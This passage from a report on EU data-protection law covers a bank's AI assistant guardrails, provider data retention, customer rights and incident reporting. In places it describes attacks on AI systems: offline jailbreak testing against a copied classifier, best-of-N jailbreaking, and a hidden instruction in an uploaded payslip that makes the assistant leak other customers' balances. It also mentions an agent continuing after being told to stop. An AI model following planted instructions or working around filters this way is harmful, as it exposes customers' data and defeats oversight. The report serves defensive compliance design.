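Such a filter is a weak defence against attackers, who can remove it or send prompts to the bank's server without using the app. They can also copy the classifier and test attacks on it offline. The automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* triggered many flags that operators could notice, but the bank sees no flags when attackers run their tests on their own phones.

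An on-device filter may also require the user's consent, an issue that a server-side filter mostly avoids. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there. It exempts transmitting a communication and what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested. The CJEU held in *Planet49* (2019) that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data.

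The EDPB's guidelines on the scope of Article 5(3), final since October 2024, distinguish between using information on the device and sending it out. If the app checks a message and tells only the customer, the check itself is probably outside the rule. If the app reports the result to the bank, the bank gains access to information from the phone, even though the phone produced it.

The customer might type a sentence about suicide, delete it and ask about her card instead. A filter on the bank's server would never receive the deleted sentence. If the app checked her draft and reported "self-harm, high" to the bank, it would collect more than the server filter, and the bank could hardly argue that this was strictly necessary to answer a question about a card. The bank would therefore need her consent, as it would if the app read the clipboard or a device number to recognise repeat offenders.

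The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would allow some access to devices without consent when the purpose is to keep a requested service secure. Until the legislators agree, the bank's safest design is a filter on the phone that warns the customer without reporting anything.

### The bank's server or a vendor's

A filter on the bank's own server adds no new recipient of personal data, and it can remove names before the message goes to the model. It can also block attacks before they reach the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the rules for Amazon's model-hosting service, makes customers responsible for what their users type and lets Amazon suspend a customer that breaks the terms or doesn't respond to its questions. A few persistent attackers could therefore put the bank's whole assistant at risk of suspension if their prompts reached the model.

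Running the filter takes staff and computing power, so the bank may prefer a vendor. Using one need not mean storing more text. Microsoft states that its guardrail classifiers store no prompts or replies. OpenAI keeps no text from its moderation service, which sorts messages into harm categories, but by default it keeps text sent to its main model services for up to 30 days.

A bank could still overlook that OpenAI's embedding service falls under the 30-day rule. If a filter used the service to compare messages with known attacks, OpenAI would hold a month of customers' messages, or 1.5 million at 50,000 a day. The bank could avoid this by computing the embeddings on its own server, or by getting OpenAI's approval for zero retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store the text after processing it.

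### What the model providers keep

Model providers monitor their own services for abuse but differ widely in what they store. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the longest retention periods. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* limits logging to prompts that Google's classifiers flag as suspicious, and AWS's *Data retention* lets customers set retention to "none" for many models.

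The following terms cover business customers using ordinary models, in versions from May to November 2026. The strongest models have stricter rules.

| Company | What it stores by default | Who can avoid this | What it may keep or do anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Prompts and replies, up to 30 days | Customers it approves | Keep images flagged as possible child abuse material |
| Anthropic | Prompts and replies, up to 30 days, and flagged text up to two years | Customers it approves | Keep classifier results, and flagged text up to two years |
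| Google | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Customers with a Master Agreement, automatically | Keep short-term copies for speed, unless the customer turns this off |
| Microsoft | A sample of text after signs of abuse, for an unstated period | Approved customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme | Run automated checks without storing the text |
| Amazon | Nothing for many models, but flagged text for most OpenAI models, up to 30 days | Everyone, for models that allow "none", and otherwise customers it approves | Keep images flagged as possible child abuse material |

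Anthropic's *API and data retention* confirms that the company's exception for flagged text applies even to customers with zero retention. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, that would be five of the bank's messages a day, and up to 3,650 in storage after two years. The bank should ask which categories trigger storage and how it can contest a mistake.

Microsoft no longer gives a retention period for Azure OpenAI data. Simon (2025) pointed out in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, that an earlier version of the company's privacy page had promised a limit of 30 days. A bank that has to tell customers how long their data are kept should get the retention period in writing.

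Microsoft's reviewers can open only flagged text or text that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and a manager has to approve their access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers work there too. Customers without human review can confirm that storage is off by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false", which gives them evidence to show an auditor.

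"Zero retention" also depends on which features the bank uses. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that Google's own models cache data for up to 24 hours by default, sometimes on disk. If the assistant looks things up through Google Search, Google stores the queries for up to three days, and customers can't turn this off. OpenAI's zero retention doesn't cover its service for storing conversations, which keeps them until the customer deletes them. The bank should check each feature before switching it on. On Amazon's service, an administrator can block every retention setting except "none" for the whole organisation, so a developer can't turn retention on by accident.

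### Stricter terms for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a minimum storage period of 30 days for text from the models it considers most open to misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these models, including Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in cases such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

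InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that AWS customers using the model had to let Anthropic receive and review their text. By November, AWS had stopped sharing this text with Anthropic. AWS now stores prompts and replies for Fable models for up to 30 days and does any human review itself.

Google Cloud's terms require users of Claude Fable 5 to share the data with Anthropic, while Anthropic states that the retained data stay in Google's cloud. One of these conflicting documents may be out of date, but the bank can't tell its customers who receives their messages until it knows which is correct.

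Even the same company's models come with different terms in different clouds. Google logs all prompts and replies for OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models for up to 30 days, whereas Amazon keeps only flagged traffic for OpenAI's models. OpenAI itself offers zero retention but may withdraw it from particular customers for particular models after written notice. When it does, it in some cases stores the text encrypted and allows human review only if the law requires it, while in others its staff may review flagged text to investigate or prevent severe risks.

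Anthropic temporarily offers some customers zero retention on Fable models, but only for "their own internal business applications". An assistant for the public doesn't seem to fit that description, although Anthropic has separate arrangements for certain products built on Claude. On Amazon's service, the offer ends on 31 December 2026.

The bank may not need these models. Amazon stores nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that can presumably explain card fees well. If the older model is good enough, the GDPR's principle of data minimisation is a good reason to choose it, because using the newer one would mean having 1.5 million messages in storage at any time.

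### What monitoring loses when nothing is stored

Under zero retention, providers can still check each message as it arrives and block it, but they can't compare messages later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers examine each interaction individually. These checks can miss an attacker who spreads a task over several accounts, or an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.

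Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one works. A provider that doesn't keep prompts could still detect some of these attempts by counting classifier flags, and Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with zero retention. But counting flags doesn't help when each request looks harmless by itself, and the provider can't search old messages after it learns of a new attack technique.

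The bank can make up for part of this loss. It has its own verdicts linked to accounts, and a day or two of text if it keeps a short buffer. It can also see that an account froze three strangers' cards, which the model provider might not recognise as abuse. The provider can notice when the same poisoned document appears at several banks.

Stolen credentials are a bigger gap. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers. A thief with the bank's access key could send prompts that bypass the bank's guardrail and logs, and the provider would be the only company able to see them. The bank can still check its bill for unexplained usage, make the key work only from its own servers and change it regularly.

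Both companies are now trying to keep monitoring without holding readable text themselves. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can store the text in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer, whose employees review them. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also runs automated checks on stored conversations, but OpenAI receives each alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert.

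Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, and its announcement quotes several who like the result. Their approval is good evidence that the design suits security departments, but little evidence of how many attacks the system catches. The announcement gives no figures for that.

These systems also don't remove the GDPR problem. If the rolling window lasts 30 days, the bank itself holds 1.5 million messages, far more than a buffer of a day or two would hold. Encrypting the text with the bank's own keys means fewer people can read it, but the bank still has to show that it needs to keep the text for 30 days.

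### Transfers outside the EU

The GDPR restricts sending personal data to countries outside the EEA. The simplest legal basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a country protects data well enough. The decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025 against a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who then appealed to the CJEU.

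Otherwise, the bank can use the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Since the CJEU's *Schrems II* judgment of 2020, companies using these clauses have had to check whether the destination country's law undermines them, and add safeguards if it does. A sensible contract includes the clauses as a fallback, because the CJEU has struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States.

Text stored on a European server still leaves the EU if the model processes it in Virginia. The EDPB also treats remote access from outside the EEA as a transfer when the person reading the text works for a separate company. The bank therefore needs to know where the provider stores the text, where the model runs and where the reviewers work.

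Providers offer different settings for where they process and store text. Microsoft's "Global" option allows processing in any country where Microsoft offers the model, but stored data stay in the customer's chosen region. Its European "DataZone" option keeps processing within EU member states. OpenAI can process and store text in the EEA and Switzerland, but only for customers with approved retention controls, and it charges 10% more for newer eligible models. Account data and usage statistics may still leave the region. When requests to Amazon's service are spread over several regions, AWS stores any retained text in the region that processes the request.

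A service with a European endpoint may still run the model outside Europe. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported in July that Claude had no European data zone on Microsoft's platform, so a model with a Swedish endpoint could run elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* confirms that Anthropic, rather than Microsoft, operates the model there and processes the data. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who said a large Dutch bank banned Claude on the platform for this reason. The account is second-hand, but other European customers publicly raised the same concern.

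Text processed entirely in Europe can still be within the reach of American law. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require companies subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever the data are stored. Encryption with a key that only the bank has can help, but it protects stored messages better than messages in use, because a hosted model needs readable text to produce an answer.

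### The New York Times order

A foreign judge can override a provider's promise to delete conversations, as a New York case showed. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the news organisations in the case argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

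The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and business customers who used OpenAI's API on default terms. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention. Europeans had no exemption at first. OpenAI told users who asked about the GDPR that it had to comply with the order while challenging it.

The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI returned to deleting within 30 days, but it had to keep much of what it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts that the news organisations had identified. The agreement appears to have exempted users in the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from the continued storage of old conversations, but OpenAI had already kept their deleted messages for months.

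If the bank had used OpenAI on default terms throughout those 136 days, OpenAI would have accumulated about 6.8 million messages from the bank's customers, whatever the bank had promised in its privacy notice. With zero retention, OpenAI would have had no stored text to preserve.

A US court order doesn't count as a "legal obligation" under Article 6 of the GDPR, because the obligation must come from EU or member state law. Under Article 48, a foreign judgment requiring the transfer or disclosure of personal data can be recognised only if it is based on an international agreement, though other grounds for a transfer may still be available. OpenAI could cite these rules in court, but because it is a US company, they couldn't stop a US judge from giving it orders.

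The standard contractual clauses require a recipient of the bank's data to notify the bank, where possible, if a foreign authority or court makes a binding request to disclose it. A preservation order doesn't require disclosure, so the clause may not cover it. The bank should add a duty to the contract to report preservation orders, so that it can switch to zero retention or another provider before months of messages accumulate.

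## After a guardrail blocks someone: appeals, data requests and incident reports

Suppose a customer moving to Portugal asks his bank's assistant how to transfer his savings to a new account there. The filter labels the message "suspected fraud", and the bank's software locks him out of online banking. What the GDPR requires next depends mainly on how badly the block affects him and whether a person had any real part in the decision.

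### A refused answer or a locked account

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. The Court held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so a bank must comply even if a customer never complains.

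| What the guardrail does | Is the effect significant? |
| --- | --- |
| Refuses one answer | Rarely, if he can reword the question or phone the bank |
| Suspends his use of the assistant | Probably not, unless he has no other practical way to reach the bank |
| Holds back a request to freeze a stolen card | Possibly, because a thief can spend money in the meantime |
| Locks his account | Very probably, because he can't pay his rent |
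| Ends his loan application | Yes, in most cases |

The last answer is the most certain because a recital of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lock that depends on how many flags an account has collected evaluates the customer's behaviour, although the bank could fairly object that its filter evaluates only a text when it refuses a single answer. The CJEU also interprets "decision" broadly. In its final guidelines on online platforms, the EDPB accepts that even choosing which content to show someone may be a decision if the consequences can be serious.

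Article 22 allows a fully automated decision in three cases: when it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. To rely on the second, the bank needs an actual law that contains safeguards, and the recital mentions laws on fraud monitoring and the security of a service. The bank's contract with the customer is a good argument for locking an account immediately overnight, when a thief could empty it before staff arrive, but a weak one for keeping it locked all week without a review.

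Article 22 also allows decisions based on special category data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. The bank should therefore never count self-harm verdicts towards an account lock.

### When someone else's score decides

SCHUFA scored people on how likely they were to repay loans and sold the scores to banks. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

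The CJEU held that the score was itself a decision if it played a "determining role" in granting credit. If the score did not count as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling rests on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The same question arises when the bank buys fraud scores from a guardrail vendor and has an employee confirm each lock. If employees confirm 98 of every 100 locks the vendor suggests, the score may be determining the outcome, or it may just be very accurate. The bank can find out by adding invented cases with wrong scores to the queue and counting how many the employees correct.

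### A review that can change the outcome

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case with similar facts. Uber's software flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and the company deactivated their accounts. For three of them, the court found that Uber hadn't shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

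Where the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the customer has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The reviewer therefore needs to see the message, the conversation around it, the guardrail's verdict and the account's recent activity, and must be able to unlock the account. The system should record what the customer said and the reviewer's reasons for the decision.

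A reviewer also needs the flagged text, which the bank may already have deleted. If the bank deletes flagged text after 30 days and the customer appeals on day 40, the reviewer will have only the words "suspected fraud, high". The bank should keep text that led to an account lock until the time for an appeal has passed, but it doesn't need to keep text that long if the guardrail only refused an answer. If the text has already been deleted, the bank can't show that the lock was justified and should normally lift it.

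The Commission's proposal to amend the GDPR would make automated locks easier to defend, because automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the decision just as effectively. Under current law, that possibility can count against a company. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported in March that an early compromise text among the member states had dropped the changes to Article 22, so the proposal may not survive in this form.

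### What the customer can see

The customer may also ask for his data under Article 15, and the bank normally has a month to answer. It must give him a copy of the data it holds about him, including his messages, the replies, the verdicts and scores, and any reviewer's notes about him. It must also tell him why it uses the data, who received them and how long it plans to keep them.

In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that a customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his data. He could learn their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the employees' own rights also had to be taken into account. The access log for the bank's full-text store should therefore record a reason each time staff access a customer's data, in words the bank would be willing to show the customer.

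If the lock was an automated decision under Article 22, the customer is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a formula is not. The bank could write that the filter reacted to a foreign account number together with a request to raise the transfer limit, and would have allowed either one alone.

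That explanation doesn't reveal the filter's threshold or its library of known attacks. The GDPR has no general security exception to the right of access, but providing a copy of the data must not harm the rights of others, which can include trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that a company claiming information is a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National laws can limit access further. For instance, anti-money-laundering law prohibits a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them.

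Withholding the verdict would protect very little, because an attacker already knows which prompts the filter blocked, and the attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* needed only that information. Exact scores are more useful to an attacker because they show how close each attempt came to getting past the filter. The bank therefore has a better case for withholding the scores, though it would have to justify this for the particular request. It can avoid part of the dispute by storing rounded scores.

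People other than the customer can also ask for their data. In the earlier example, the customer's message about her depression names her former husband. If he asks for his data, the bank may be able to tell him that it holds a request about a joint account, but it should not send him her message.

The bank should expect more of these requests. According to DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz Ausgabe 11/2026* (2026), the data protection authority in Lower Saxony received 4,022 complaints in 2025, about 70% more than the year before, partly because chatbots now draft them. In its editorial, DataAgenda expects companies to receive more access requests and objections as well. Article 12(5) lets the bank refuse a request, or charge for it, if it is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A request does not meet that standard just because a chatbot wrote it as a long letter full of legal citations.

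A bank customer doesn't currently have to explain why he wants his data, so he can request it to prepare a claim against the bank. Turki reports that the Commission's proposal could let companies resist requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A customer contesting a fraud flag might then have to argue about his motives before getting his data.

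### Finding one person in a pseudonymous log

If the log contains only keyed tokens, the bank can still find the customer's entries:

1. He logs in, which confirms who he is without another copy of his passport.
2. The key service computes his token for each month whose key the bank still has. For six months of verdicts, that normally means six tokens.
3. The log service searches for those tokens and returns the entries to the employee handling the request.
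4. The bank looks up the conversation numbers in those entries and asks the guardrail vendor and any other processor for the matching records.

The process shouldn't require an analyst to see the customer's name next to the verdicts about him. It will miss his name in other customers' messages, and the bank can find those mentions only by searching the text it still holds.

Article 11 of the GDPR becomes relevant once the bank has destroyed a month's key. It doesn't require a controller to keep extra information just to identify people later. If the bank can show that it can no longer identify the customer, it must tell him so where possible, and the rights of access, erasure and restriction no longer apply unless he supplies information that identifies him. For example, he might know that he froze a card at 14:02 on 3 April, which would let the bank find the entry. A bank that still has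 the key can't rely on Article 11 just because the search is inconvenient.

### Erasure and objection

Article 17 requires the bank to erase data it no longer needs, data it processed unlawfully, and data whose use the customer has successfully objected to. This duty doesn't apply where a law requires the bank to keep the data, or where the bank needs it for legal claims. In the credit variant, the bank could therefore refuse to erase the event log during the six-month minimum.

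The bank also has to correct a mistaken fraud flag under Article 16 of the GDPR, even if the customer doesn't want everything erased. If the bank changes only the log entry, the account may still have three flags in the counter that triggers a lock, and the next innocent question may lock it again. The bank should remove the flag from the counter, from the filter's training data and from any vendor's list of risky tokens. It may keep a short note that it lifted the lock, since the customer might claim compensation.

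Under Article 21, the customer can object to processing based on legitimate interest. The bank must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override his interests, or needs the data for legal claims. It probably has such grounds for scanning messages in memory, because otherwise any attacker could switch off the filter by objecting. It would struggle to find compelling grounds for using his messages to improve the filter, because it has 50,000 other messages a day to choose from.

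The guardrail therefore needs a per-account setting that excludes an account from sampling and training while scanning continues. While the bank considers an objection, the customer can also demand under Article 18 that the bank restrict the data, which mostly means storing them without using them. The bank could not do this if its only control were an "erase everything" button.

### When an attack leaks other customers' data

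Suppose the credit variant is in use on Monday 6 March 2028 and today's reporting rules still apply. At 09:00, the bank becomes reasonably certain that a hidden instruction in an uploaded payslip made the assistant reveal 300 other customers' balances. The server had not checked whose accounts the balance tool was reading. At 14:00, the bank classifies the attack as a major incident under DORA.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | By when |
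| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | The bank | Its financial supervisor | Monday 18:00, with an update by Thursday 18:00 and a final report within a month of the update |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The bank, as controller | The data protection authority | Thursday 09:00, if feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The bank, if the risk to people is high | The affected customers | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The bank, as provider, if this is a "serious incident" | The market surveillance authority, for a bank usually its financial supervisor | 21 March at the latest |
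| NIS2 | The hosting company, if the law covers it and its own service suffers a significant incident | The national cybersecurity authority or response team | A warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours and a final report a month later |

DORA has the shortest deadline. A bank must submit its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major and, in general, within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, also covers banking, but banks follow DORA's reporting rules instead.

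Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the bank has 72 hours to report a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the bank without undue delay. According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the member states want to extend the deadline to 96 hours, but this is only a negotiating position. White reports that the member states also prefer national reporting portals to the single EU portal the Commission had proposed.

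The GDPR report should include the approximate number of people affected. If the log records which account each tool call opened, the bank can write to only the 300 customers affected, but if it holds only daily totals, the bank may have to warn everyone whose balance the tool could reach. Logging too little about the assistant's actions can therefore alarm customers unnecessarily, and it does almost nothing for their privacy because the bank's account system already holds their balances.

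Article 73 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not cover the general assistant. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

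The leak may not count as a "serious incident". The closest category is a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The CJEU held in the Bulgarian tax case that a successful attack doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but a server that never checked who owned an account would be hard to justify. Providers already subject to equivalent reporting rules have to report only breaches of these obligations under Article 73 of the AI Act, and DORA may well count as equivalent. A bank that leaks data could therefore still have to report the incident under both the AI Act and DORA.

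The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in September 2025. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft also covers the overlap between these reports and those under other EU laws.

Under the AI Omnibus, some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead, mainly when the same company developed both the model and the system. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute makes an exception for financial institutions' systems that financial authorities supervise. If the weakness lies in a model with systemic risk, the model's developer may also have to report to the AI Office. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the Commission doesn't treat such a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

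### Keeping evidence while deletion continues

After the leak, the bank can use an evidence hold, which copies the relevant records into a separate store and lets normal deletion continue. This is narrower than switching off all automatic deletion, which someone at the bank will probably suggest. Over a 90-day investigation, switching it off would add 4.5 million messages to the store, nearly all from customers who had nothing to do with the attack.

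In this example, the hold could contain the attacker's 40 messages, the payslip, the 300 balance lookups, and the versions and settings of the model and filters. The bank should also save the attacker's tokens for the months involved before it destroys the keys. A digital fingerprint of each file lets the bank show later that the file hasn't changed. Each hold needs a named owner, a reason, a list of people with access, and a date when it ends unless renewed.

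If the bank keeps unflagged text for only a day, it has to put a hold on deletion within that day. The guardrail can start a temporary hold automatically when one account opens several strangers' balances, and an employee can confirm or cancel it the next morning. The bank should send the same short list of conversation numbers to the vendor and the model provider, because their copies expire too. A court may demand more, as the order against OpenAI showed, but a bank that can already produce the relevant records is better placed to argue for a narrow order.

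Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. Disabling the balance tool to stop the leak seems permissible, since it isn't an investigation and the bank can undo it. Retraining the filter on the attack and overwriting the old version would be risky. The bank should first save a copy of the whole configuration and mention the planned changes in its initial report.

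### Monitoring staff prompts

Suppose the bank also gives its employees an assistant for drafting letters and a guardrail that looks for customer data in their prompts. *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), from Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, gives employers a good reason to install such a guardrail. Datatilsynet has received many breach reports about staff who put personal data into public AI tools against internal rules. It concluded that rules alone are often not enough and that employers should add technical measures where possible. It also suggests logging employees' use of AI and carrying out spot checks to verify that the measures work.

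The main limits on such monitoring come from *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court. A Romanian company had asked an engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company recorded his messages for about a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. The Court found that Romania had violated his right to private life because its courts hadn't properly protected it. Among other things, they hadn't examined whether the company had told him in advance that it might read the content of his messages.

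National courts must consider whether the employer gave clear notice before monitoring began, how extensive it was, and whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow. They also look at the employer's reasons, any less intrusive methods, the consequences for the employee and the safeguards. A ban on private use doesn't by itself make monitoring lawful, because an employer can't reduce private social life at work to zero.

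A staff guardrail can meet most of these demands by warning an employee before she sends a customer's account number and logging only the type of data it found. Managers could receive monthly totals for each department. The bank should require a specific suspicion and a second person's approval before anyone reads a prompt, and it should tell staff about this procedure beforehand. Employees ask assistants about pregnancy, illness or a quarrel with their manager, and a spot check of full prompts would expose those conversations.

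In many countries, the employer must also involve employee representatives. In Germany, the elected works council has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Hamburg Labour Court held in 2024 that a works council couldn't stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer had no access to the data. A guardrail with central logs gives the employer that access, so the same argument no longer applies. An agreement with the works council can set detailed rules, but the CJEU held in December 2024 that such agreements can't lower the GDPR's standard of protection.

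The bank should also keep guardrail flags out of performance reviews. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so ranking employees by their flags could make the guardrail a high-risk system.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Belgium's Autorité de protection des données announced a decision on 17 November 2026 about an app for creating personalised chatbots (*L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*). The company behind the app had trained its models on users' conversations. The authority accepted legitimate interest as the legal ground for training on ordinary conversation data, partly because users could reasonably expect this and the company had added safeguards, but it found that the company needed explicit consent for sensitive data and didn't have it. The authority reprimanded the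 company and gave it four months to comply, with a penalty of up to €2,000 a day after that if it didn't.

The decision helps a bank that wants to train its filter on ordinary messages, though customers who ask about an overdraft may be less likely to expect this use of their messages than people who build chatbots for fun. It also means the bank should remove messages about illness before training. DataAgenda's November issue likewise reports that Article 9 covers sensitive data that people type into chatbots without being asked.

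Rijo (2026) reports in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* that on 17 September the Regional Court of Cologne barred Snap from reusing data from its My AI chatbot for advertising without a legal basis. Each violation could cost Snap up to €250,000. A federation of consumer organisations brought the case, so this was a civil judgment, not a regulator's fine, although the court adopted reasoning from two data protection authorities.

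In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million over its legal basis for processing personal data, its privacy information and its lack of age checks. Denmark's authority, Datatilsynet, was more lenient with the municipality of Kerteminde, whose use of AI it investigated after press reports. The municipality had limited its computers to one AI tool, assessed the risks and prohibited staff from entering personal data. Datatilsynet reminded it to consider technical measures as well and closed the case.

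None of these decisions concerned a guardrail's security logs. A bank that keeps flagged prompts for 30 days to investigate attacks can draw on the Belgian authority's reasoning about users' expectations, but it can't cite any of these decisions as approval of the 30-day period.

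## A worked design for moderation records

No authority has yet approved a format for a guardrail's security log, so the bank has to design its own. The design below is for the general assistant, with changes for the credit variant where the AI Act requires them. It uses one log entry per check and a separate encrypted store for the messages the filter flags.

### The nine fields

Suppose that on 12 March 2027 someone uploads a payslip containing a hidden instruction, and the input filter blocks it. The entry would look like this:

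| Field | Example | Purpose | Duty it serves | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 12 March 2027, 09:14:07 | Put events in order | GDPR security, incident reports | Security analysts |
| Session | Account token c81e, conversation 5520 | Link attempts from one account | DORA monitoring, access requests | Analysts see the tokens, and only the key service can match them to customers |
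| Versions | Input filter 4.2, rule set 31, model build 0212 | Repeat the check under the same conditions | Testing of security measures, AI Act logging for the credit variant | Analysts and developers |
| Policy category | Instruction in uploaded file | Show which rule matched | Access and correction, AI Act logging | Analysts |
| Score band | Far above the threshold | Separate clear cases from near misses | Data minimisation, because a band reveals less than a score | Analysts |
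| Action | Blocked | Show what happened to the customer | The right to contest an automated decision | Analysts and complaints staff |
| Reviewer | Staff token r17, "confirmed", 11:40 | Show who checked the verdict and what they decided | Human review, accountability | Complaints staff and auditors |
| Expiry date | 10 June 2027 | Trigger deletion | Storage limitation | Everyone with access to the log |
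| Text pointer | A random number, or nothing | Lead to the stored text | Data minimisation, GDPR security | The reviewer assigned to the case |

The session field combines a monthly account token, made with a keyed hash, and a random conversation number. The versions field must cover both the classifier and the rule set, because changing a threshold can reverse a verdict even when the software stays the same.

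Four score bands should be enough: far below the threshold, just below, just above and far above. The bank can draw its sample of near misses from the "just below" band. It can no longer calculate exactly how many past messages a new threshold would have blocked, but it can estimate the number with artificial prompts.

Line managers cannot access the reviewer field, because they could use it to compare reviewers' speed. The category field in the general assistant's log never contains "self-harm", because the bank keeps only a daily total of those flags.

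With the false alarm rate assumed earlier, about 99% of prompts would have no text pointer. The buffer for unflagged messages is separate from this record and holds everything for 24 hours. A message gets a pointer only if an alarm or an employee moves it to the encrypted store.

### Encryption and access

Encrypting the whole log with one key would protect it from someone who steals a disk, but not from an employee who can open the log for routine work. The bank can instead give each flagged text its own key:

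1. The logging service creates a random key and encrypts the text with it.
2. The key service encrypts that key with a master key, which it never releases.
3. The logging service puts the encrypted text in one store and the encrypted key in another, and writes the pointer in the log.
4. A reviewer who needs the text gives a reason. The key service checks that the case belongs to that reviewer, decrypts the key and records the access.
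5. On the expiry date, the deletion program destroys the key and the text.

A reviewer needs a second person's approval to see a text from someone else's case. Developers never receive real text, because they can test the software with invented messages.

Barberá recommends encrypting logs, putting strong access controls on them, and monitoring who opens them. She also warns that logs collected over time can reveal patterns about people even when single entries reveal little. An analyst should therefore be able to search by token but not export months of entries without approval.

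These controls protect only the copies the bank knows about. The EDPS gives the example of debugging functions left on in a live system, which can expose detailed information. A debugging log that prints every prompt would store copies outside these controls, so after each release the bank should send a prompt containing a test phrase and search its ordinary server logs for that phrase.

### Retention tiers

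| Tier | General assistant | Credit variant | What can extend it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events (the nine fields) | 90 days | Seven months | An evidence hold |
| Flagged text | 30 days, or two days if a reviewer finds a false alarm | The same | An appeal against a locked account or a stopped application |
| Incident evidence | Until the case closes | The same | Renewal by a named owner every 90 days |

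These periods are a design choice and give the bank no legal safe harbour. A supervisor could find 90 days too long for an assistant that faces few attacks, or too short for one whose attacks usually come to light after four months. The bank should adjust the periods to fit its own incidents.

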